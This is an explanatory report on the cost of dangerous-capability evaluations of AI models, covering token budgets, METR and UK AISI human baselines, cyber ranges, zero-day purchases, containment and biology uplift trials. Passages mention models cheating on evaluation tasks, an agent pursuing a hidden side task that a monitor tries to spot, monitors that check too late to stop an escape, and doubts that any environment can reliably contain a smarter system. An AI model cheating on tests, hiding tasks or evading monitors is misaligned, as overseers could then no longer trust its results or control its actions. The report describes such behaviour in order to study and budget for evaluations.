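The institute gives an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but its own examples imply a higher one. In those examples, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a week's work. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens about 1,000-fold, which requires an exponent of about 1.7 in the formula above. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the exponent is about 1.9.

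One possible explanation is that the exponent belongs to the reverse equation, which gives human time as a function of tokens. In that case *k* would be between 1.0 and 1.43, because 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43. UK AISI credits the fit to forthcoming work and does not print the equation, so the direction is uncertain.

The table projects the cost of one 40-hour task under each reading. It assumes that a one-hour task uses 2 million tokens at $0.85 per million, or $1.70 in total.

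| How tokens grow with human time | Increase from 1 to 40 hours | Tokens for a 40-hour task | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.7 | 13 times | 26 million | $22 |
| k = 1.0 | 40 times | 80 million | $68 |
| k = 1.43 | 194 times | 390 million | $330 |
| UK AISI's rounded examples | 1,000 times | 2 billion | $1,700 |

Other evidence is mixed. No model that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a range that takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. From the same starting point of 2 million tokens per hour, the predicted budget for 20 hours is 40 million tokens if *k* = 1.0, which is close, and 145 million if *k* = 1.43, which is far too high. However, this comparison covers only one range.

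The time horizons suggest faster growth. The strongest models' horizon became seven times longer when the token budget became 20 times larger, which implies that the tokens needed grow with task length to the power of about 1.5. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without written reasoning, also found that models used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens on questions that take humans ten times as long, an exponent of about 1.2. Its questions were not agentic tasks, so the comparison is loose.

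Most of this evidence fits a computing cost that grows with task length raised to an exponent between 1.0 and 1.5. Running twenty 40-hour tasks five times each would cost about $6,800 with an exponent of 1.0 and about $33,000 with an exponent of 1.43. Based on UK AISI's rounded examples, the same runs would cost $170,000.

All of these projections are probably too low for a real budget, because they start from the cheapest successful run. An evaluator does not know in advance which run will succeed or how many tokens it will take, so the token limit on each run has to be well above the minimum. Failed runs then use every token up to that limit.

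Data on long tasks are also limited. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's current suite has 31 tasks that METR estimates take humans eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured human times. A projection to 40 hours therefore goes well beyond most of the measurements it is based on.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Any given level of ability gets cheaper over time, which pushes the computing bill down. The price per token can fall, and newer models can need fewer tokens for the same task. The estimate by McFadyen and colleagues implies that, to solve a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty, the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, which came out a year earlier. The saving was about a third on TerminalBench and about a fifth on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear saving on FrontierMath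 or Humanity's Last Exam. These figures cover only output tokens, but most of an agent's bill comes from input tokens.

The savings matter most to an evaluator who wants to repeat an old test. But a dangerous capability assessment usually tests the newest model on the hardest tasks it might solve, and such assessments do not get cheaper in the same way. METR quotes a 2026 paper in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues write that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, but "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure".

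UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator therefore cannot safely skip the tasks that an older model already solved.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in December 2025 that the hourly cost of the best AI agents is rising. He defines it as the price of having a model do a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a person. If the hourly cost stays the same, a task twice as long costs twice as much, but if it rises with task length, the longer task costs more than twice as much.

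Ord used a METR chart that shows how the time horizon of several models grows with spending. He looked for the cheapest point on each model's curve, and for the point where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only about 1%. At their cheapest points, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer.

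Hourly costs were much higher near the top of each curve. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord acknowledged that his sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, takes the opposite view. It estimates that an agent working on tasks at its 50% horizon costs about 3% as much as a human, and thinks this share is stable.

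The case against Ord depends on why the bill is growing. A model may use more tokens because the task is bigger, just as an engineer costs eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job, or because it uses more tokens for each hour's worth of work. Only the second makes agents more expensive relative to people. If better models mainly extend the range of tasks they can do at a small fraction of the human cost, token use can rise quickly while the hourly cost stays flat.

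The chart is also open to a technical objection because it shows what happens when METR cuts off an agent early, not the best the agent could do with a small budget. An agent that expects a long run may not give its answer until late, so its curve overstates how much cheap work has to cost. Ord noted that some curves jump at the end for this reason. Better tests at small budgets would probably reduce his lowest hourly costs, but they would not show whether the costs near the top are stable.

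For an evaluator, the costs near an agent's maximum performance matter more. Someone using an agent for ordinary work can stop where it is cheapest, but METR spends well past the point where performance levels off to make sure it has found the maximum. A 40-hour task would cost $144 at 3% of a $120 hourly wage, but $4,800 at the $120 an hour Ord calculated for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. Even on Redwood's view, the bill would grow in proportion to task length.

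METR ran a more recent experiment on only one task, the NanoGPT speedrun, according to a 2026 article in The Decoder, an AI news site. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR allowed each run up to $10,000 for tokens and computing. It then estimated the "expenditure horizon", the most an agent can spend while still achieving at least as much as a person with the same money.

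The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR considers very uncertain. The best agents got real gains of only 1 to 1.5%. This supports Ord's point that agents lose their cost advantage as spending grows. But further gains were hard to find because the contest had already gone through many rounds of improvement. METR also did not include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.

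A single run of a test at this level can cost as much as a whole suite of capture-the-flag tasks. When METR checked the apparent gains, some of them, including GPT-5's, turned out to be random noise.

### What happens to the bill

The scenarios below start from the earlier worked example, in which running 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times each cost $3,550. They apply three changes: the token price halves, the tasks take a person twice as long, and the newest model costs five times as much per token as its predecessor, as Claude Mythos Preview did compared with Opus 4.6. The two columns use *k* = 1.0 and *k* = 1.43, and all the figures are calculated, not measured.

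| What changes | Tokens grow in proportion to task length | Tokens grow faster than task length |
|---|---|---|
| Token price halves | $1,775 | $1,775 |
| Task length doubles | $7,100 | $9,600 |
| Price halves and length doubles | $3,550 | $4,800 |
| Price halves, length doubles and the newest model costs five times as much | $17,750 | $23,900 |

If token use grows in proportion to task length, the token price has to halve each time tasks double in length to keep the bill the same. A 20% price cut, such as the one between the last two versions of Claude Fable, would leave the bill 60% higher when tasks double in length. The premium for a new top model affects the bill more than either the doubling or the price cut, but it may not last. Mythos 5.1, for example, lists at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

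If evaluators lengthened their tasks as fast as UK AISI's cyber time horizons grew, doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks would be about 5.9 times as long after a year. To keep the bill flat, token prices would have to fall by about 83% if token use grew in proportion to task length, or by about 92% with the higher exponent.

Greater efficiency could cover much of that. If newer models needed only a quarter of the tokens after a year, as on the capture-the-flag tasks, prices would have to fall by only about a third for growth to be proportional. But the saving applies to tasks that models already solve. On tasks at the edge of a model's ability, many runs fail, and a failed run uses its whole budget however efficient the model is.

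## What do expert hours, test materials and secure test environments cost?

In theory, the 1,000 or so runs of METR's time-horizon test take about a day of computing, but METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to produce a result. Staff do most of the work during that time. Before the test can run, people have to write the tasks and measure how long experts take to complete them, and they have to repeat this when the tasks become too easy.

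### Where the staff time goes

The main runs are the only part that is mostly computing. Staff have to set up access, do the elicitation, fix what breaks and check for cheating. Keyword searches and language models flag many of the suspicious runs, but people have to read them and decide any new scores. For a model that anyone can download, METR also has to find a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.

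The computing is fast because test runs can be done in parallel and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. Staff work is harder to speed up because much of it has to happen in order. Reviewers can't look for cheating until the runs finish, and some runs may have to start again if the token budget was too small.

Even finishing in a single day assumes generous access to the model. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, researchers often share one connection to an unreleased model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. If an average run uses 10 million tokens, 1,000 runs use 10 billion, and finishing them in a day requires about 7 million tokens a minute. With a cap of one million a minute, they would take about a week.

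Computing may cost METR about as much as staff time, though its description includes neither the computing bill nor the number of staff involved. If its runs cost as much as UK AISI's cyber runs, which averaged $10, then 1,000 of them would cost $10,000. Two people working full time for one to two weeks would work 80 to 160 hours, which would cost $8,000 to $16,000 at $100 an hour.

Checking for cheating could easily grow to take more time than the other jobs. If software flags 5% of 1,000 runs and three reviewers each spend half an hour on every flagged run, the checking takes 75 hours, nearly two working weeks for one person. That total rises in proportion if models cheat more often, which Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios they are starting to do.

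### What it costs to time an expert

METR gets most of its human completion times from contractors. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement from early 2025, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, and possibly more for very skilled people. Applicants qualify by doing a sample task. METR pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. It records contractors' screens and audio so that staff can check for cheating.

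*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has the largest published count of these attempts, more than 800, which took people 2,529 hours in total. METR's staff made 249 of them, on tasks that take seconds. Contractors made the other 558, on the seven RE-Bench problems and on HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. The paper used 97 of HCAST's 189 tasks, a total given in *Think Fast*.

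Of the 558 attempts, 286 (51%) succeeded, though an appendix gives the number of attempts as about 460, which would make the success rate 62%. At the advertised base rate, the 2,529 hours cost about $253,000. That averages about 8.8 paid hours, or $880 before bonuses, per successful attempt. Nearly all of the time went into the longer tasks.

In a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein, who worked on HCAST, estimated from memory that the HCAST attempts cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. His estimate is compatible with the calculated $253,000, which also covers RE-Bench, but both figures are rough.

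Unlike the other tasks, RE-Bench gave each contractor a fixed eight hours to get the highest score possible, and METR used the average score as the target for models. One attempt therefore costs $800 at the base rate, or $5,600 for one attempt at each of the seven problems. These contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the target.

Contractors spend part of their paid time on things other than solving the task. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, they spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had partly forgotten.

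On a few real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Hiring people who already know the material would cut the hours but change the measurement, because the models also start without that background.

### The price of longer tasks

To budget for a longer task, an evaluator needs a pay rate and a success rate:

cost per successful attempt = hours per attempt × hourly pay ÷ share of attempts that succeed

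The table uses METR's base rate of $100 an hour. The success rates are assumptions, guided by METR's finding that often fewer than half of attempts on its longer tasks succeed. The bonus column adds $150 for each hour of a successful attempt.

| Length of task | Assumed success rate | One attempt | One successful attempt | The same with the top bonus | Three successful attempts, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
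| 2 hours | 60% | $200 | $330 | $630 | $1,000 |
| 16 hours | 40% | $1,600 | $4,000 | $6,400 | $12,000 |
| 40 hours | 25% | $4,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 | $48,000 |

The 40-hour task is 20 times as long as the 2-hour task, but a successful attempt costs 48 times as much because more people fail. An evaluator also needs several successes per task, since completion times vary widely from person to person. METR's paper has about three or four successes for each of the longer tasks it timed people on.

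These figures assume that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. If failed attempts lasted half as long on average, each success at the 40-hour task would cost $10,000 instead of $16,000.

METR's contractors often gave up early, partly because of how METR paid them. Someone who expected to fail could earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to another task. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but when it calculated a time horizon for them the way it does for models, it got only about 1.5 hours, which it considers artificially low. Paying people to persist would probably produce more successes, but the remaining failed attempts would take longer and cost more.

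The $100 rate may also be too low for the longest tasks. Rein said that these tasks require people with more specialised expertise, who charge more and still fail more often. At $200 an hour, every figure in the table except the bonuses would double.

An evaluator also has to obtain the tasks. In February 2024, METR offered outsiders three times the estimated cost of having a person do each task, plus a bonus for qualities such as relevance to a serious threat. *Bounty* lists the terms, which also included $200 for a detailed specification and a 10% chance of $200 for an idea that METR developed into a specification. At $100 an hour, the base price of a finished task would be $600 for 2 hours of work, $4,800 for 16 hours and $12,000 for 40 hours. Adding the cost of three successful attempts brings the totals to $1,600, $16,800 and $60,000.

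On these prices, timing people on a task costs more than building it, but Rein said creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part. The bounty doesn't cover the cost of METR's own staff, who have to reject unsuitable tasks, adapt good ones to the test software and look for errors. That work continues after the task is finished. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and corrected 53 others, together 40% of the total. Some had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others were easy for a model to pass by a trick.

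### When models outgrow the tasks

In the same revision, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The extra tasks made the results more precise. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

METR still relies on estimated human times for 26 of the 31 long tasks. Even if each of the 26 took exactly eight hours, getting three successful human attempts at each would cost $156,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour and a 40% success rate.

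METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the larger suite "nearly saturated", meaning that models solve nearly everything in it. With so few failures, METR has little data for estimating a time horizon. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, extending the suite from 16 to 40 hours, which is 1.3 doublings, would keep it useful for less than six more months. At the 89-day doubling time METR estimates for the period since 2024, it would add about four months.

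The cost of the tasks per model depends on how many models the evaluator can test before the suite saturates. Thirty 40-hour tasks at $60,000 each would cost $1.8 million. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Spread over 26 models, the $1.8 million comes to about $69,000 each. If the suite gave useful results for only six models before it saturated, the cost would be $300,000 each. By the projections in the previous section, the computing for five runs of these tasks would cost between $10,000 and $50,000 per model, which is less than the tasks would cost in either case.

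Fithian's results also suggest that carefully timing many short tasks is poor value, and that the expensive long ones provide most of the information. He found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard the task is for a model. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to regular.

Replacing a test suite adds the cost of re-testing older models, because scores from different suites are not directly comparable. METR had measured 33 models with its original tasks and re-tested 14 of them. It left out some because they were no longer available and others because they were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. At 1,000 runs each, the 14 models required about 14,000 runs, not counting any new models.

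In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with 11 contributors. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

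Software can score a capture-the-flag task for any number of models at almost no expense, but an expert has to read every answer to an open-ended task, so the labor cost recurs with each model. If a researcher needs two hours to judge one design, judging 50 designs from one model takes 100 hours, and judging 50 from the next takes another 100.

Some assessments study the developer itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Two people working full time for those 11 weeks would work 880 hours, which would cost $88,000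 at $100 an hour, although METR may have used more or fewer people.

The work also required agreement on what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check little of the reasoning behind the published conclusion.

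### Security specialists and cyber ranges

Public capture-the-flag challenges can give cyber tests a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have attempted each one in competition and the organisers often record how long the first solution took. But competitors also post their solutions online, where a model may have learned them. UK AISI therefore commissions private challenges and has to arrange the human baselines itself, as Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

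Specialists also work directly with the models. Ghanem described how institute staff give a model hints on a hard task to see how much help it needs, and play an unsophisticated attacker who asks it for advice. In early 2025, staff still found human grading the quickest way to judge malware that a model had written. Like METR's open-ended tasks, this work has to be repeated for every new model.

A cyber range is much more expensive to build than a capture-the-flag task. Ghanem gave several reasons:

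- A simple challenge needs a few software containers on one flat network, usually running Linux. A range needs firewalls between its machines and several operating systems, including Windows.
- The clues have to fit together. A document on one computer might reveal how another part of the network works, and tools that generate ranges automatically are bad at this.
- To test whether the model can avoid being caught, the range needs realistic defensive monitoring.
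- Scoring has to show whether the attack had its intended effect, which may mean imitating industrial equipment.

UK AISI decided to run its ranges on powerful physical servers, each hosting many virtual machines. The institute found that most existing ranges were built to train people or dated from an earlier generation of AI. Ghanem thought that few suitable ranges exist because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

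He gave no price for building a range. The cost of timing people on one is easier to estimate. A 20-hour attempt at The Last Ones would cost $2,000 at METR's rate, or $5,000 per success if 40% of attempts succeeded.

Biology tests also require specialists to write questions and probe the model by hand. Five virologists working three eight-hour days each would cost $12,000 at METR's rate for software engineers, though that rate may be too low for virologists. Evaluators also pay volunteers to take part in biology studies as test subjects, which is a separate expense.

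### Unpublished software flaws

The most expensive test material with a quoted price is a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

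At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, while running the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in the earlier example cost $3,550. Canal's range comes from market prices for a project he had not yet built, not from actual spending. A benchmark like this could also stop being useful quickly, because a flaw is no longer a zero-day once the software's maker learns of it. Keeping the flaw secret to protect the test would leave the software's users exposed.

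One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself. That would save the cost of buying them, but it would mean letting a model search for weaknesses in software that other people depend on.

### Keeping the model contained

Isolation and monitoring became a more pressing expense after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but few figures exist for what evaluators spend on them. The closest comes from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Growth picked up significantly after OpenAI responded to the incident. The figure covers all of its safety and alignment research, with no separate amount for test environments, so it is better evidence of the direction of spending than of the amount.

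Part of the cost of a test environment comes from making it harder for a model to escape. UK AISI's virtual machines help because the institute controls the whole network and can run unpatched software in it fairly safely. Chan told Axios that better isolation and monitoring help, but he doubts that anyone can build a reliably secure environment for a system much more intelligent than its builders.

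Monitoring an agent with a second model also uses tokens. METR has tested this by giving agents a hidden extra task alongside an HCAST task and asking another model to spot it. Detection depended on how strong the two models were, so a cheap monitor may not be good enough for a strong agent.

The cost of monitoring depends mainly on when the monitor reads the agent's record. In the earlier invented example, an agent works for 200 steps and adds 500 tokens to its record at each one, so the finished record is 100,000 tokens long. At $5 per million tokens, reading it once costs $0.50, or $500 for 1,000 runs. But a monitor that reads the record only at the end can't stop an escape. A monitor that checks after every step has to reread the record each time, as the agent does, which roughly doubles the token cost if both have the same price per token.

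## What does a trial with human participants cost?

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people who ran the trial. That is more than 500 times the computing cost of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in the earlier example. The money paid for 153 participants over eight weeks, a laboratory, and a team that worked on the trial for more than a year. Only nine participants completed the main task, which is too few to show whether AI makes success twice as likely.

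### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people with a chosen level of skill and decide at random who gets the model's help. The control group usually has only the internet, because the trial has to measure what the model adds to information that anyone can already find. Graders then score the results without knowing who was in which group. A common measure of uplift is the risk ratio:

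risk ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A risk ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. Careful organisers register their main measure in advance, so they can't pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

The table lists the costs, with examples from the $1.9 million trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial in detail. The last column is a judgement.

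| Cost | What the laboratory trial needed | Grows with the number of participants? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Advertising at universities, on social media and at community events, then screening | Yes |
| Pay | An hourly wage and a bonus for finishing | Yes |
| Laboratory and materials | A laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous work, separate space for each group, reagents, DNA sequencing | Partly |
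| Supervision | Safety training, and safety officers during the sessions | Partly |
| Safety and ethics review | An ethics board, a biosafety committee and an advisory board | Hardly |
| Grading | Staff to test the samples without knowing which group they came from | Yes |
| Analysis | An independent statistician to assign the groups, a written analysis plan, records of searches and AI use | Hardly |

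Keeping the control group away from AI also takes work. The organisers gave participants laptops and blocked AI tools on them and on the network, including AI answers in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a METR researcher from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods.

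Hong and colleagues put 76 people in a group with internet access and 77 in a group that could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

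Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

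Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success just missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with AI, 63% without). Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis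 after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The trial measured how well the models performed when novices used them, which may be well below what the models can do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Training the participants more might have produced a larger effect, but it would have cost more and made them less like ordinary novices.

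### Where the $1.9 million went

METR's post gives only the total. Hong and colleagues say that participants received hourly pay and a bonus but don't give the amounts, so any breakdown has to rely on assumptions.

Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 148 hours each and 22,600 hours in all. At $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates in a computer-based trial described below, their pay would have come to about $634,000 before bonuses. Four staff for one year, at an assumed $150,000 each including overheads, would add $600,000. That would leave about $670,000 for the laboratory, equipment, materials, reviews and everything else.

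AI use cost very little. The heaviest user in the AI group used 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Even if all 77 people had used that many, with every token billed at Claude Opus 4.1's output price, the total would have been about $8,000.

The full cost may have been higher than $1.9 million. The paper's acknowledgements list staff at several AI developers, universities and suppliers who helped, and METR's figure may not include their time.

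METR argues that the cost of a trial is less of a barrier than people assume, because building a good set of biology questions can cost a similar amount. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Evaluators can run a question set on each new model for little more than the price of the tokens, while a trial needs new participants every time. METR responds that models now beat most such benchmarks within months, so the two costs per year of use are closer than they look. This is a fair point about benchmarks used to show that a model is worse than an expert, but evaluators can still use an old benchmark to compare two models until both get nearly everything right.

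### How many people a trial needs

The organisers based the size of the trial on pilot simulations, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Detecting a gap that large takes about 75 people per group. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but even these were too high.

The number of people needed depends on the two success rates and on how much risk of a wrong answer the organisers accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. The second figure is called the power of the trial. With these choices, the standard approximation is

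people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 318

or about 320 people per group and 640 in total, four times the size of the 2025 trial. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. That choice would reduce the number to about 250 per group. With the 76 or so people the trial had in each group, the two-sided formula gives 80% power only if AI raises the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

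When p₂ is twice p₁, the formula simplifies to

people per group = 7.85 × (3 ÷ p₁ − 5)

so halving the success rate of the control group more than doubles the size of the trial. Most participants in a trial like this fail whether or not they have AI, and their failures say little about the difference between the groups. The 2025 trial cost about $211,000 for each of its nine successes.

The table estimates the cost of each group size in two ways, both based on the $1.9 million total. In the lower estimate, half of that total is a fixed cost for design, review and analysis, and the rest is $6,200 per participant. Pay at $28 an hour would account for about $4,100 of the $6,200. In the higher estimate, the whole cost is $12,400 per participant.

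| Success rate without AI → with AI | People per group | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% → 4% | 1,140 | $15 million to $28 million |
| 6.6% → 13.2% | 320 | $4.9 million to $7.9 million |
| 12% → 24% | 160 | $2.9 million to $4.0 million |
| 20% → 40% | 80 | about $1.9 million to $2.0 million |
| 6.6% → 21.6% | 80 | about $1.9 million to $2.0 million |

The last row shows that a trial of the 2025 size is large enough for some purposes. METR's post gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that would matter for policy, and a trial with about 80 people per group can detect that. A government that would act only on an uplift that large has no reason to pay for 640 participants. It would need the bigger trial if a rise from 7% to 13% would also change its decision, for example because many people might attempt the attack.

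Organisers can also change the task to get more information from each person. Hong and colleagues suggest a longer trial, which would give more people time to finish. If running for 16 weeks instead of eight raised the success rate without AI from 6.6% to 12%, the trial would need half as many people for twice as long. Total pay would stay about the same, but the organisers would need less laboratory space and have fewer people to recruit. More people might drop out, though. In the eight-week trial, 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions.

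Another option is to measure success at intermediate steps. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, and a trial with about 200 people per group could reliably detect an improvement from 55% to 69%. But an improvement at one step is weaker evidence of an improvement in the whole process, since someone who fails any core task can't produce the virus.

### Written plans and computer tasks

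Most uplift trials avoid the laboratory and ask participants for written plans or answers, which experts or software can score. These trials are cheaper partly because they take hours instead of weeks. Scoring on a scale also helps, because every participant then adds information, including those who do badly. For scores of this kind, the approximation is

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

where *d* is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group.

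Early trials were smaller. OpenAI gave biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, according to the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. If OpenAI split both sets of people evenly, each comparison was between two groups of 25. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

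*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares this and other earlier studies. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between teams with and without an AI model. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been detectable, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

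Developers have run small trials too. Anthropic's had 8 to 10 people per condition, and scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. A trial this small can only give a rough estimate of uplift, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

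Gupta and colleagues also describe a much larger planning trial at Amazon, which tested a model before its release. Amazon and its partners invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable results. Each of them spent six hours writing a plan for an imaginary attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. About a third then spent another four hours revising their plan with the model's help, so the trial tested whether the model could improve an existing plan as well as help write a new one.

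The 527 participants were divided among four kinds of weapon and three groups, leaving only roughly 45 people in each combination. The trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and tested again until the model no longer crossed the threshold. The paper gives no cost for either round.

Grading probably cost more than the participants' time. The participants produced about 700 plans, including revisions. Each plan received four to six ratings from a pool of 67 experts, for a total of 2,800 to 4,200 ratings. If each rating took an hour at $100, grading would have cost $280,000 to $420,000. The participants' 3,900 hours would have cost about $108,000 at $28 an hour. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could do a first round of scoring for experts to check, but they want to test this against fully human grading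 before relying on it.

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, ran the computer-based trial that paid $28 an hour. Its 57 novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours per task. Participants in the coding tasks earned $50 an hour. If everyone had used all the time allowed, pay would have come to about $44,000:

420 hours × $50 + 816 hours × $28 ≈ $44,000

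AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts. The trial could be this cheap because it reused existing question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which together cost an estimated $3.3 million to build.

| Trial | Participants | Hours per person | Estimated pay | What it cannot show |
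|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory) | 153 | up to 156 | $634,000, at an assumed $28 an hour | Whether novices could set up a laboratory and obtain materials |
| Gupta and colleagues (written plans) | 527 | 6, or 10 for about a third | $108,000, at an assumed $28 an hour | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
| Zhang and colleagues (computer tasks) | 57 | up to 13 per task | at most $44,000, at the rates paid | Whether better answers lead to better laboratory work |

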